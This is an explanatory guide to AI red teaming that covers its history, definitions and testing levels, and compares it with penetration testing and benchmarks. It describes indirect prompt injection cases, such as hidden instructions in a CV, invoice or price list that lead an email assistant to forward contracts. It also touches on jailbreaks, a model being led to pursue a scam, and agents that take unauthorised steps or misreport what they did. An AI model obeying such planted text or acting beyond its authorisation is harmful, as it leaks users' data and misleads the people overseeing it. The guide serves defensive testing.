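# AI red teaming for newcomers: testing prompts, pipelines, plugins, agents and system dynamics

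## What AI red teaming is

AI red teaming is a structured search for failures in an AI system. Testers, who may be people or programs, act as attackers or as ordinary users whom the system could harm. They type requests into a chatbot, plant documents where a search function will find them, or send messages to an automated assistant, and they record what goes wrong so that someone can fix it. Most of the work today concerns generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, and especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

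AI red teaming includes both prompt-level and system-level testing. Prompt-level testing, the kind many newcomers picture, means sending inputs to a model and judging its output. It can catch problems such as a rude reply. In system-level testing, the tester takes the model together with the software, data, permissions and people around it, and judges what happens as a result. If a confidential file ends up in a stranger's inbox, some of the causes are usually outside the model, and finding them requires system-level testing.

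### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the practice, dates the US military's formal use of the term to as early as the 1960s. The term took on a somewhat different meaning after the September 11 attacks and the intelligence failures in Iraq, when a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth began to teach officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans, which a red team can do without imitating an enemy.

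In computer security, red teams still mostly played the role of an enemy. In the 1980s the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, used red teams to test classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same job. After 2001 the exercises expanded beyond penetration testing (searching a computer system for exploitable weaknesses) to test physical security and whether staff could be deceived.

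AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" from security. Microsoft dates its AI red team's work to 2018, but Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had a military or security background. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, held a public red-teaming competition that the White House co-hosted. Thousands of people signed up to test eight language models, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). One task was to get a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem, and another was to make it reveal a fake credit card number. Contestants attacked the models by typing, and CSET observed that the event gave onlookers the impression that AI red teaming is mainly about prompts.

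### Competing definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which testers often carry out under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. The 2023 US executive order on AI used the same words and added that dedicated teams using adversarial methods do most of this work, looking for problems such as discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and openings for misuse.

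Feffer and colleagues call this wording strikingly vague, and they have a point, because it doesn't specify which behaviours count, who besides the developers should take part, what resources the testers get or what anyone must do with the findings. Practice was just as loose. In the six publicly reported exercises they examined, some organisations ran a single round, while others returned repeatedly to what the first round had found. One team looked for risks to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful". Depending on the exercise, the testers were handpicked specialists, paid crowdworkers, conference-goers or other language models. The exercises also differed in their threat model, the description of who might cause harm, what they want, what they can access and what they could do.

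In the narrow sense, AI red teaming means getting a model to produce unwanted output. CSET (2025), reporting on a December 2024 workshop, describes a typical exercise in which testers learn what the model is not supposed to do, then try prompts until one makes the model do it. A prompt that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid is called a jailbreak. CSET had argued in an earlier piece on DEF CON that this work is more like stress testing software than like red teaming in the security field. The narrow definition also leaves out AI systems that don't take text input, and attacks such as stealing the model itself.

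Other organisations start from the whole system. Microsoft describes the practice as probing for security vulnerabilities and safety risks in end-to-end systems, "not just individual models". The generative AI guide from OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, covers problems ranging from flaws in the model to faults in how developers have connected it to other software. Majumdar and colleagues go further. They see red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should begin before anyone has built anything, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. In their view, a company that only attacks its finished product has missed the point. This definition is closer to Fort Leavenworth's than to the NSA's. Its weakness is that nearly any honest review of a project would qualify, so it is hard to say when a company has *not* done red teaming. *Comparison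 requires valid measurement* (2026) complains that people now use the term so broadly that it is difficult to frame an argument about it.

People also disagree about whether an adversary is essential. Participants in CSET's workshop generally thought so, but CSET notes that some red-teamers disagree, saying that much safety testing does not involve imitating an attacker. Practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) were similarly split. Those at firms hired to test other companies' systems spoke of adversarial simulation. Others emphasized catching harmful content early, and one compared the job to that of an internet content moderator.

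It makes sense to include ordinary users in the definition, because an AI system can harm people even when nobody attacks it. But the wider the definition, the less readers learn from a company's announcement that it has red-teamed a product. They also need to know what the testers tested and whose role they played, such as an attacker's or an ordinary user's. No common standard provides that information yet. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still repeats the assessment that the field is fragmented and lacks standardised methods.

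### Security and safety

Security means protecting a system and its data from attackers. If an attacker copies the file that contains a company's model, or extracts customer records through a function connected to the model, security has failed, even if the model never produces offensive text.

Safety means preventing harm to users and others. For example, someone might ask a chatbot in good faith how much of a medicine to take, and the answer might be a dangerous dose. A conventional security test would not find this problem, because it involves no attacker and no stolen data.

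Many failures involve both security and safety. Suppose an outsider sends an email that causes an automated assistant to forward an employee's correspondence with her doctor to a stranger. This is a security failure because the company has lost control of its data, and a safety failure because the employee has been harmed in a way that a software update can't undo. CSET thought that the narrow, prompt-based idea of red teaming favours safety and neglects security. Current guidance tries to cover both. For example, the manual announced on OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page deals with security, safety and robustness together. A team needs both kinds of expertise, since a skilled intruder may not recognise bad medical advice and a doctor may not think to check file permissions.

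### How a language model produces its output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Repeating this can produce a whole letter or computer program. The model can use only what training has left in its internal numbers and what is in its context window, which is all the text it reads at one time, including instructions, user messages, documents and the results of earlier actions.

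The software picks each token partly by chance. After "The meeting is on", the model might give "Tuesday" a probability of 60% and "Thursday" 30%, so two people who send the same request may get different answers. Developers control the amount of chance with a setting called temperature. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. If one token scores 2 and another 1, the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second at temperature 1, and about 7.4 times as likely at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the top-scoring token.

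Commercial services often give different answers to the same input, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round the results of addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the batch size changes the order of addition. The tiny difference that results can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested a small reasoning model that chose the top-scoring token at every step and stored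 numbers at low precision. Its accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of its responses by 9,000 tokens, when only the hardware set-up and batch size changed.

One attempt at an attack is only a sample of how the system responds. If an attack works once in a hundred attempts, five attempts will all fail about 95% of the time. Red teamers therefore often report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach a stated goal, under a stated number of tries and method of judging. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded.

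### Instructions and data in one stream

A chat model receives a conversation as a single string of tokens, although the chat window shows separate speakers. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) usually come first, followed by the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any documents the software has added. The *Transformers documentation* from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and the software to run them, shows how a program joins the messages into one string and puts special marker tokens between them to indicate who is speaking. Different models need different markers, and a model performs much worse with the wrong ones. The markers work because the model was trained with them. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* explains that language models "operate on linear sequences of tokens" and have no built-in special handling for roles.

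Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares this arrangement with the old telephone network, where voices and control signals shared a line and a caller who whistled the right tone could command the switch. Sending the control signals over a separate channel, which became a standard in the 1980s, stopped the whistling from working.

Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, and it is not clear that anyone can give them a separate one for each. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues for pessimism in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for security professionals who assume they have seen the problem before. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as the name field of a web form, and the database executes them.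 Programmers can prevent this completely because they can tell the database engine which text is a command and which is a stored value. A language model has no such built-in distinction and only predicts the next token. Developers can reduce the risk by training the model to prioritize the system prompt or by marking untrusted text, but neither measure creates a boundary that the model cannot cross.

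The resulting weakness is prompt injection, in which text makes an application follow instructions it should not obey. The injection is direct when the user types the text and indirect when the text arrives in other content. David C gives an indirect example in which a recruiter uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model may well comply, even though he has never used the recruiter's software. David C expects that prompt injection may never have a complete cure and advises developers to limit the damage a misled model can do. If he is right, a red team learns little from finding one successful injection. It learns more by finding out how much harm the injection can lead to, which depends on what the model has access to.

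### The email assistant

In a hypothetical example, a company gives each employee an email assistant. The firm that builds the underlying model and sells access to it is the provider. The company is the deployer because it puts the model to use. The assistant reads the employee's mailbox, searches company documents, drafts and sends mail, and edits the calendar. Its system prompt contains instructions to act only for that employee and to keep confidential material inside the company.

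An employee asks an AI assistant to answer a supplier's question about delivery dates and arrange a call. Before the model runs, the software searches the company's files and copies relevant passages into the context window. This step, called retrieval, is part of the pipeline, the fixed steps that handle data before and after the model runs, such as search, filters and display. Some of those steps are guardrails, which are filters or checks outside the model that block or change inputs, outputs or actions.

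The assistant needs plugins, also called tools, to look at the calendar or send the reply. These are functions outside the model that the model can call. The model produces only text, so it calls a tool by writing a request in an agreed format. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context window, and the model takes it into account in its next step. The assistant is an agent because the model chooses its own next steps and calls tools repeatedly to pursue a goal.

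It can also send real mail to real people, so testers would first need rules of engagement, the written agreement on what they may touch, which methods they may use and when they must stop. They could then examine the assistant at five levels:

- In its prompts, they would check whether anything an employee types can get the model to write what the system prompt forbids, such as a threatening letter to a colleague.
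- In its pipeline, they would check whether the document search hands over files that the employee has no right to open, and whether the filters overlook hidden text in incoming mail.
- In its plugins, they would check whether the sending function accepts any recipient at all, and whether its permissions reach further than the job requires.
- In its behaviour as an agent, they would check whether it takes steps during a long task that nobody asked for, such as cancelling one meeting to make room for another.
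- In its system dynamics, the behaviour that arises over time from interaction among agents, people and software and that no single part shows alone, they would watch what happens when hundreds of these assistants answer one another's mail and a mistake in one mailbox becomes a source for the next.

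## How AI red teaming differs from security testing and benchmarking

The company that deploys the email assistant probably pays for several kinds of testing already. A program scans its servers every week, a contractor tries to break in once a year, and the provider publishes the model's scores on safety tests. What AI red teaming adds depends on what these methods look for and when they stop.

### Five established methods

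Vulnerability scanning is the quickest kind of security test. A program identifies the operating systems and applications on a set of machines and compares them with a database of known flaws, such as outdated versions and missing patches. The scan ends when the program has checked every machine on its list. NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* says that scanners often report flaws that don't exist. Scanners also rate each flaw separately, so they may rate several weaknesses "low" even if together those weaknesses give an attacker access to the payroll system.

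In penetration testing, people attack a system to confirm which flaws they can exploit. NIST says most of these tests involve looking for combinations of flaws that give more access than any single flaw would. Testers typically work under "specific constraints" (NIST glossary, *penetration testing*), such as a ban on certain tools. They stop when they have covered the agreed targets, or earlier if the next step would cause damage. For example, a tester who gains access to a payroll database can report it without changing any records.

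Cyber red teaming tests the organisation as well as its machines. NIST's glossary describes a red team exercise as a "simulated adversarial attempt to compromise organizational missions or business processes". The team has a goal, such as copying the plans for a merger, and uses any permitted route that works, which may be a phone call to the help desk. NIST's catalogue of security controls (in the copy on STIG Viewer) presents these exercises as an extension of penetration testing that also examines whether the organisation can defend itself effectively. An exercise ends when the team reaches its goal, the defenders shut it out or the agreed time is up.

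In a bug bounty, an organisation publishes a list of products and some rules, and offers to pay outsiders who report valid flaws. The outsiders look for whatever earns a reward, and nobody has to examine the dull parts. Each hunt ends when the hunter files a report or gives up, but the programme may stay open for years.

Benchmarking comes from machine learning rather than security. An evaluator gives one or more models the same fixed set of tasks, scores the answers by the same method, and stops once every answer has a score.

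| Method | What it looks for | When it ends | Example with the email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanning | Known flaws in software and settings | The program has checked every machine on its list | The scan finds an outdated mail library on the server |
| Penetration testing | Flaws that testers can exploit, alone or together | The testers have covered the agreed targets, or the next step would cause damage | A tester gets from a forgotten trial account into an employee's mailbox |
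| Cyber red teaming | A route to a chosen goal, and gaps in the defenders' response | The team reaches the goal, the defenders stop it or time runs out | The team tries to copy the merger plans and records whether anyone notices |
| Bug bounty | Any flaw that qualifies for payment | The hunter reports or gives up, while the programme stays open | An outsider reports that calendar links reveal private entries |
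| Benchmarking | Performance on a fixed set of tasks | The evaluator has scored the last answer | An evaluator sends 500 saved requests for threatening letters and counts the refusals |
| AI red teaming | Ways the system can fail or do harm, including ones nobody has listed | The agreed time runs out, or further attempts reveal little that is new | A tester hides an instruction in an invoice and adapts it to what the assistant does |

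AI red teaming has no natural finishing point, so someone has to decide how wide a range of attacks a system must withstand before testing stops. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through "break-fix cycles", rounds of attack and repair that continue until a system withstands a wide range of attacks.

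### Random output and missing patches

Because a language model's output varies, an attack that works once may fail the next time. Some ordinary software is just as unpredictable. NIST lists race conditions among the flaws that penetration testers commonly exploit. In this kind of race condition, a program briefly runs with more privileges than its user has, and the attacker must act during that time. An otherwise identical attempt fails if it comes a few milliseconds late.

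The bigger difference is that a successful attack on a language model is harder to diagnose. In conventional software, an engineer can usually read the code, find the vulnerability and remove it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that after a prompt succeeds against a language model, testers still don't know how likely it is to work again, why it worked or what other approaches might have the same effect. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that some conventional software is opaque too, for instance when its code is secret or badly documented. But somebody can normally read that code, whereas even a model's developers can explain only parts of its behaviour. This opacity is a harder problem than random output because repeating an attack doesn't show testers why it worked.

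Many AI weaknesses also have no complete patch. Researchers have known for over a decade that small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and Sinha and colleagues report little progress in preventing this. By contrast, a small code change often fixes a conventional flaw, though there are well-known exceptions.

One exception is Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, which save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting the work early. When the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work leaves traces from which an attacker can infer secrets. No general fix exists, and the guessing accounts for much of the processors' speed. Another exception is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell one another which internet addresses they can reach. The original design has networks accept these announcements without proof, so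 one network can attract traffic meant for another. Too much of the internet depends on the protocol for anyone to replace it.

Security teams live with both problems by blocking known attacks individually, making new ones harder to carry out, and putting other defences around the weak part. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. They also recommend the security practice of keeping one catalogue for types of weakness and another for individual vulnerabilities in particular products. A red team could record prompt injection in the first catalogue as a weakness that stays open. In the second, it could record the route by which an invoice made the email assistant forward a file, which the company can close.

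Bullwinkel and colleagues are more hopeful than David C about prompt injection. They expect it to follow the same course as the buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and may end up running an attacker's code. Buffer overflows still occur, but layers of defence have made them much less of a problem.

Unpatchable flaws are more common in AI than in conventional software, where they are the exception. Openly released models make the problem worse because a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Sinha and colleagues therefore suggest that testers may need to allow more time and involve more organisations before they publish such a flaw.

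### Undefined harm and well-meaning users

Harmful AI output is harder to judge than a security failure such as a login page accepting the wrong password. In one test, Microsoft's red team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss, without mentioning gender. The testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. A single picture of a male boss with a female secretary breaks no obvious rule. Any fault would be in the proportions across all the pictures, and someone has to decide which proportions are acceptable.

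Conventional testers also disagree, but mostly about how serious a flaw is. NIST gives the example of a file server that sends passwords unencrypted. A scanner may rate this as a moderate risk, but it hardly matters if the server is public and nobody uses a password. With the image generator, people can disagree about whether there is a flaw at all.

Testers may also imitate users who mean no harm. In another Microsoft test, the red team played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, someone seeking mental health advice and someone who expressed an intention to self-harm. The testers held multi-turn conversations with a chatbot to see how it responded. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how well it did, so the case only shows how such a test can be run. The team was also working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for these tests. The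 guidelines describe the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort the possible harms by severity.

Testing whether a model replies cruelly to a grieving user would fall outside NIST's definition of a red team exercise, which requires a simulated adversary. A vulnerability scan or penetration test would also be unlikely to find such a reply. Yet Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user receives it by accident than when someone has worked to extract it. This attention to ordinary users is the clearest of the claimed differences from security testing. It is less new in product safety, where engineers have always had to consider people using a product as intended.

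AI red teamers who spend their days reading disturbing output may need psychological support and permission to stop, which is seldom a concern when testing the security of a system such as a mail server.

### A branch of cyber red teaming?

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should be a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Part of their evidence comes from an earlier literature review by several of the same researchers, covering 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. They compared which stages of an engagement the papers mentioned:

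- No AI paper reported the pre-engagement stage, in which the team and its client agree on goals and rules.
- No AI paper reported scanning the target or analysing it for vulnerabilities.
- No AI paper reported exploiting conventional software, but all 99 reported exploiting an AI component.
- The cyber papers covered the stages better as a group, but none reported exploiting an AI component.

The contrast is sharp, but some of it may come from how the papers were sorted, since a paper is likely to count as AI red teaming because it attacks a model. Research papers are also a poor record of what working teams do. An academic with a new jailbreak often has no client to agree on rules with, and Microsoft's AI red team, for example, does scan conventional software. The counts support only the narrower claim that the two groups publish separately and leave different things out.

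Most AI products consist of one or more models inside layers of ordinary software, and an attacker will target whichever part is weakest. A team that attacks only the model, or only the software, therefore imitates a real attacker poorly. Sinha and colleagues observe that critics have faulted jailbreak researchers for this mistake. Some of these researchers work to raise their success rates slightly without asking whether the forbidden content is available through a web search.

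Cyber red teams also have decades of practice to share. They write rules of engagement, model realistic attackers and use large tool collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit. Open-source tools for AI red teaming are mostly research code, often without regular maintenance, and many don't cover the software around the model. Cybersecurity also has established procedures for warning everyone affected by a flaw. AI developers could have used these procedures when researchers found a way to extract training data from a model. The researchers told OpenAI, which patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. They also set out the obligations that testers and the host organisation have to each other.

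Cyber red teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and networked household devices, and the paper presents AI as the next addition. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), supports this view. CISA classes AI red teaming as a form of testing and evaluation, and urges AI evaluators to learn from more than four decades of software testing instead of starting from scratch.

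Others hold that AI differs in kind from ordinary software. Some have proposed separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bug bounties with their own rules. Another objection is that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*, which reports on a panel of practitioners, distinguishes traditional testers, who examine networks, software and infrastructure, from AI red teamers, who examine the behaviour, decisions and outputs of models.

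Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities don't, because attackers take the easiest path, whether or not it runs through a model. They add that safe parts can combine into a vulnerable system, and insecure parts into a secure one if the right controls surround them. For example, the email assistant's model is insecure if it sometimes obeys hidden instructions, but it can't email a contract to a stranger if the mail server blocks every outside address. A team has to examine the model and the server together to know this.

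The reply is convincing where there is an attacker, but much weaker for the distressed user, who isn't trying to attack the system. Sinha and colleagues partly allow for this. They advise cyber red teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about psychological harm, and chemists or virologists about whether a model could help someone develop a weapon. Such a team would follow cybersecurity's procedures but rely on other fields for much of its judgement. Their argument also doesn't settle who should run a disclosure centre. The training-data case shows a need for coordination, which an existing security body or a new AI one could provide.

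### Why a fixed set of prompts is a benchmark

Suppose the company buys a list of 500 requests for threatening letters, sends them all to the email assistant and finds that it refuses 490. This exercise is a benchmark, although the prompts are hostile and the seller may well call it red teaming, because every prompt was chosen in advance and the assistant's answers didn't affect what it was sent next. The score is useful because the company can run the same list on a competing model or on next month's version and compare the results, but the list can't reveal kinds of failure that it doesn't test for.

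A red teamer would start with the ten letters the assistant did write. If most of them quoted earlier correspondence, she might suspect that quoted mail makes the assistant less careful, and design her next attempt to test this. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* describes the practice as "an interactive, iterative process", unlike running through a saved list.

Bullwinkel and colleagues add that benchmarks measure harms that people have already defined. When Microsoft's red team wanted to know how a scammer might use a persuasive language model, it first had to invent the scenario. The testers got the model to accept the scam as its goal, then connected it to speech software so it could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. Someone could now write a benchmark for automated scams, but it would depend on this kind of exploration. Other teams at Microsoft run the standard safety benchmarks.

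Guidance for evaluators also separates the two activities. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers only benchmarks and was open for comment until the end of March 2026. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for evaluations, leaves red-team testing out of its scope but counts refusal testing as a part of red teaming that evaluators can automate. It is doubtful that refusal testing counts as red teaming when the test is a fixed list of prompts.

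A red-team finding can become a benchmark item. Suppose a tester hides an instruction in an invoice and the assistant forwards a contract to an outside address. The team recreates the situation with an invented mailbox, the altered invoice and a harmless request, such as a summary of the day's mail. It then sets a rule for judging the result, such as failing the assistant if the mail log shows the contract leaving the company. Because the assistant's output varies between runs, the team also decides how many times to run the test. Anyone can then repeat the test after each update.

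AgentDojo is a benchmark for testing whether outsiders can hijack AI agents. Each scenario combines an ordinary user task with a malicious one, and the hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. CAISI ran AgentDojo's existing attacks, then added new ones it had developed with the UK AI Security Institute through red teaming. New attacks matter because developers can fix the exact cases in a public benchmark, so a better score may mean only that old attacks have stopped working. Competitions are another source of new attacks, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains.

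### Two hard cases

A contractor who tests a chatbot's login page and finds that it allows unlimited password guesses has done a penetration test. The product contains AI, but the contractor would have tested the login page of a library catalogue in the same way.

Microsoft's AI red team found a comparable flaw in a video-processing AI application. It used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, so an attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the server to request internal resources on the attacker's behalf. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. The flaw was not in the model, yet Bullwinkel and colleagues include the case among their AI red team's operations. That is reasonable because the team was responsible for the whole application. The login test could also be part of AI red teaming if the testers went on to check what the chatbot would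 do for an intruder, such as reveal another customer's conversations. A buyer would learn nothing about the model from the login test alone, and a company that advertised it as AI red teaming would be misleading its customers.

The other hard case is a scanner that writes its own prompts. A program that sends a saved list of prompts to a chatbot is running a benchmark. The same is true if it first rewrites each prompt by a fixed rule, such as putting the text into another alphabet, because the list and the rule determine every prompt in advance. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red teaming framework, can also use language models to write variations on a prompt and score the replies, and it includes attack strategies that adapt over several turns. A program that chooses its next prompt based on the last reply does what a human tester does in prompt-level red teaming, but much faster.

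The adaptive scanner does a narrow kind of red teaming. People choose its goal and its judge, and it looks for new ways to cause a harm that someone has already named. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models are good at judging whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. A scanner that uses a language model as its judge might also pass a polite, accurate reply that would be inappropriate for someone in mourning.

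## The levels of testing and the common attack categories

A team can test the email assistant at five levels. The levels differ in what is tested, what the tester controls and what counts as a successful attack.

### The five levels

At the prompt level, the team tests the model together with its system prompt. The tester controls the input, which may be text, an image or sound, and succeeds if the output breaks a rule the team agreed on beforehand, even if it has no effect outside the chat window.

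At the pipeline level, the team tests the steps around the model, such as the document search and the filters. The tester controls what enters those steps, such as a file in a shared folder, and succeeds if a step lets through something it should have stopped. These tests can be run without the model. OWASP's *AI security testing* advises testers to query the search index directly with different users' credentials and check that each user gets only the passages they are allowed to read. An index that returns a forbidden passage fails the test even if the model doesn't use it, because the data has already left its protected area.

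Plugin tests can leave out the model as well. The tester writes the request the model would normally write, choosing the recipient and attachment, and submits it directly to the email-sending function. The attack succeeds if the function carries out a request it should have rejected. OWASP recommends this test because a rule that exists only in the system prompt, such as a ban on writing to outside addresses, gives no protection once the model follows an injected instruction to break it.

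At the agent level, the tester gives a model with tools a whole task to complete and controls some of what it encounters, such as an incoming email or a tool that returns an error. The attack succeeds if the agent takes an action the user didn't authorise. The tester checks for this in the mail log and the calendar, because the agent's own account of what it did may be wrong. The tests need to run for many turns, because safeguards that work on the first turn may fail by the tenth.

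In system dynamics testing, the team tests many agents, people and programs together over days or weeks. The tester controls the starting conditions and perhaps one or two participants. The test succeeds if it finds a harmful pattern that appears only when the parts run together, such as a wrong delivery date that spreads from mailbox to mailbox until everyone treats it as confirmed. The tester also has to run each part alone to show that the pattern doesn't appear there.

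Testers have less control at each level, from prompts to system dynamics. When they test a model through its prompts, they choose nearly every word of the model's input, but in a test of several hundred assistants they control little beyond the starting setup. Tests of agents and system dynamics therefore usually take longer and are harder to repeat.

### OWASP's four parts and Microsoft's products

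OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the work into four parts, which only partly match the five levels:

- The model part includes prompt-level testing, but also the model's origin, malware hidden in its files and the security of its training data.
- The implementation part covers guardrails, retrieval and plugins, so it combines the pipeline and plugin levels.
- The system part covers servers, suppliers, stored data and limits on use. A penetration tester would examine much of this too.
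- The runtime part covers agents that exceed their role, AI components that interact badly and people who trust the output too much. It combines the agent level with system dynamics.

OWASP's four parts overlap. Jailbreak tests appear under both model and implementation. A team that found the email assistant's sending function too powerful could report it under implementation, where the plugin tests are, or under system, where OWASP puts "excess agency". The five levels separate plugins from filters because different engineers usually repair them. But they leave out the training pipeline, which OWASP's model part covers, so a company that trains its own models would need to add it.

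Microsoft's red team has mostly tested products that are more than a bare model. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots (Microsoft's term for AI assistants). The figures cover more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. They count products rather than hours of work or flaws found, and a team can test a copilot just by typing prompts into it. They also have no separate category for agents, so they don't show how much testing Microsoft did at that level.

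### Where a finding belongs

A finding belongs to the level where the weakness lies, whatever channel the attack came through. Sorting findings by channel would help developers little, because every attack that misleads a language model reaches it through the context window, and most findings would end up under "prompts". Bullwinkel and colleagues also separate the weakness from the channel, recording the system, actor, technique, weakness and impact of an attack as separate entries. One way to locate the weakness is to ask what the company would have to change to stop the attack.

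Suppose a supplier's price list contains a hidden instruction to send the current contract to an outside address. An employee asks about prices, retrieval copies the passage into the context window, and the assistant sends the contract. The company can't retrain the provider's model, but it can change which documents retrieval accepts from outsiders, how the software marks them and what checks run afterward. The finding is therefore at the pipeline level. If the sending function also accepted an address it should have refused, that is a second finding, at the plugin level.

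OWASP recommends separating the possible causes by adding the document through the route an attacker would use, then confirming that the search returns it, and only then checking whether the model follows its instructions. The provider might classify the result differently from the company. If the provider had trained the model to ignore instructions in marked documents and the model followed one anyway, the provider would have a prompt-level weakness to work on.

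Suppose an employee uses a jailbreak to make the model write a threatening letter, and an output filter blocks the letter before she sees it. The weakness is in the model, so this is a prompt-level finding, and the pipeline has passed its test. The attack would succeed for a tester with direct access to the model but fail for one using the finished product. The report should include both results. The letter did no harm, but the filter is now the only protection against this attack, and the company should know this before anyone loosens the filter.

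One operation can produce findings at several levels. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe one in which testers wrote prompts in a language with little training data to discover an application's internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Under this rule, the model's disclosure of the functions is a prompt-level finding, the route by which the injected text reached the model is a pipeline finding, and the functions' release of the data is a plugin finding.

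The weakness may also lie in the pipeline rather than the model. Researchers reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the length of each token as it crossed the network. Only a more secure way of sending the replies could prevent this.

### Four catalogues

Teams don't have to invent their own list of attacks. Four public catalogues are in common use, and they serve different purposes.

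The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications helps developers decide which risks to deal with first. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, then leaking of sensitive information. Third is excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Supply chain risks come fourth, followed by poisoning of data or models and by unbounded consumption, the uncontrolled use of computing resources. The last four are misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in embeddings and unsafe handling of a model's output. Hidden context includes the system prompt and other text that users aren't meant to see. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a search uses to compare the meaning of passages.

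Earlier editions relied on expert opinion. For this one, the project also collected 7,714 reported incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*. A vote among practitioners still counted for about 75% of the ranking, and the incidents for 25%. Prompt injection stayed first although clean public examples of it are less frequent, while misinformation rose because the records showed extensive harm from it. Since the ranking is still mostly a matter of judgement and incident records omit whatever nobody noticed or reported, a low rank isn't a good reason for a team to skip an entry.

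The list also mixes attacks (prompt injection), weaknesses (excessive agency) and harms (misinformation), so one incident can match several entries. If the email assistant follows a hidden instruction and sends out a contract, the incident counts as prompt injection, excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure.

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a companion list for systems that act, covers problems such as memory poisoning, privilege escalation (gaining permissions one shouldn't have), cascading failures and the abuse of trust between agents, according to OWASP Hub's *OWASP GenAI Security*. The 2026 LLM list distinguishes models that serve as components from models that serve as actors. A team should use both lists once a model has tools, lasting memory and permission to carry out actions. The email assistant meets these conditions if it remembers earlier tasks.

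MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS for people who need to imitate or detect attackers. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. Both divide attacks into tactics, which are stages such as reconnaissance, and techniques, which are ways of carrying out those stages. ATLAS also contains case studies, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) added a label for the evidence behind each technique, such as "feasible" for one that has worked in a research or academic setting. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes software for re-enacting attacks, beginning with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

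ATLAS changes quickly. MITRE counted 66 techniques in version 5.0.0, from autumn 2025. By November there were 84, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and another version followed in February 2026. A tester who claims to have covered ATLAS should therefore name the version.

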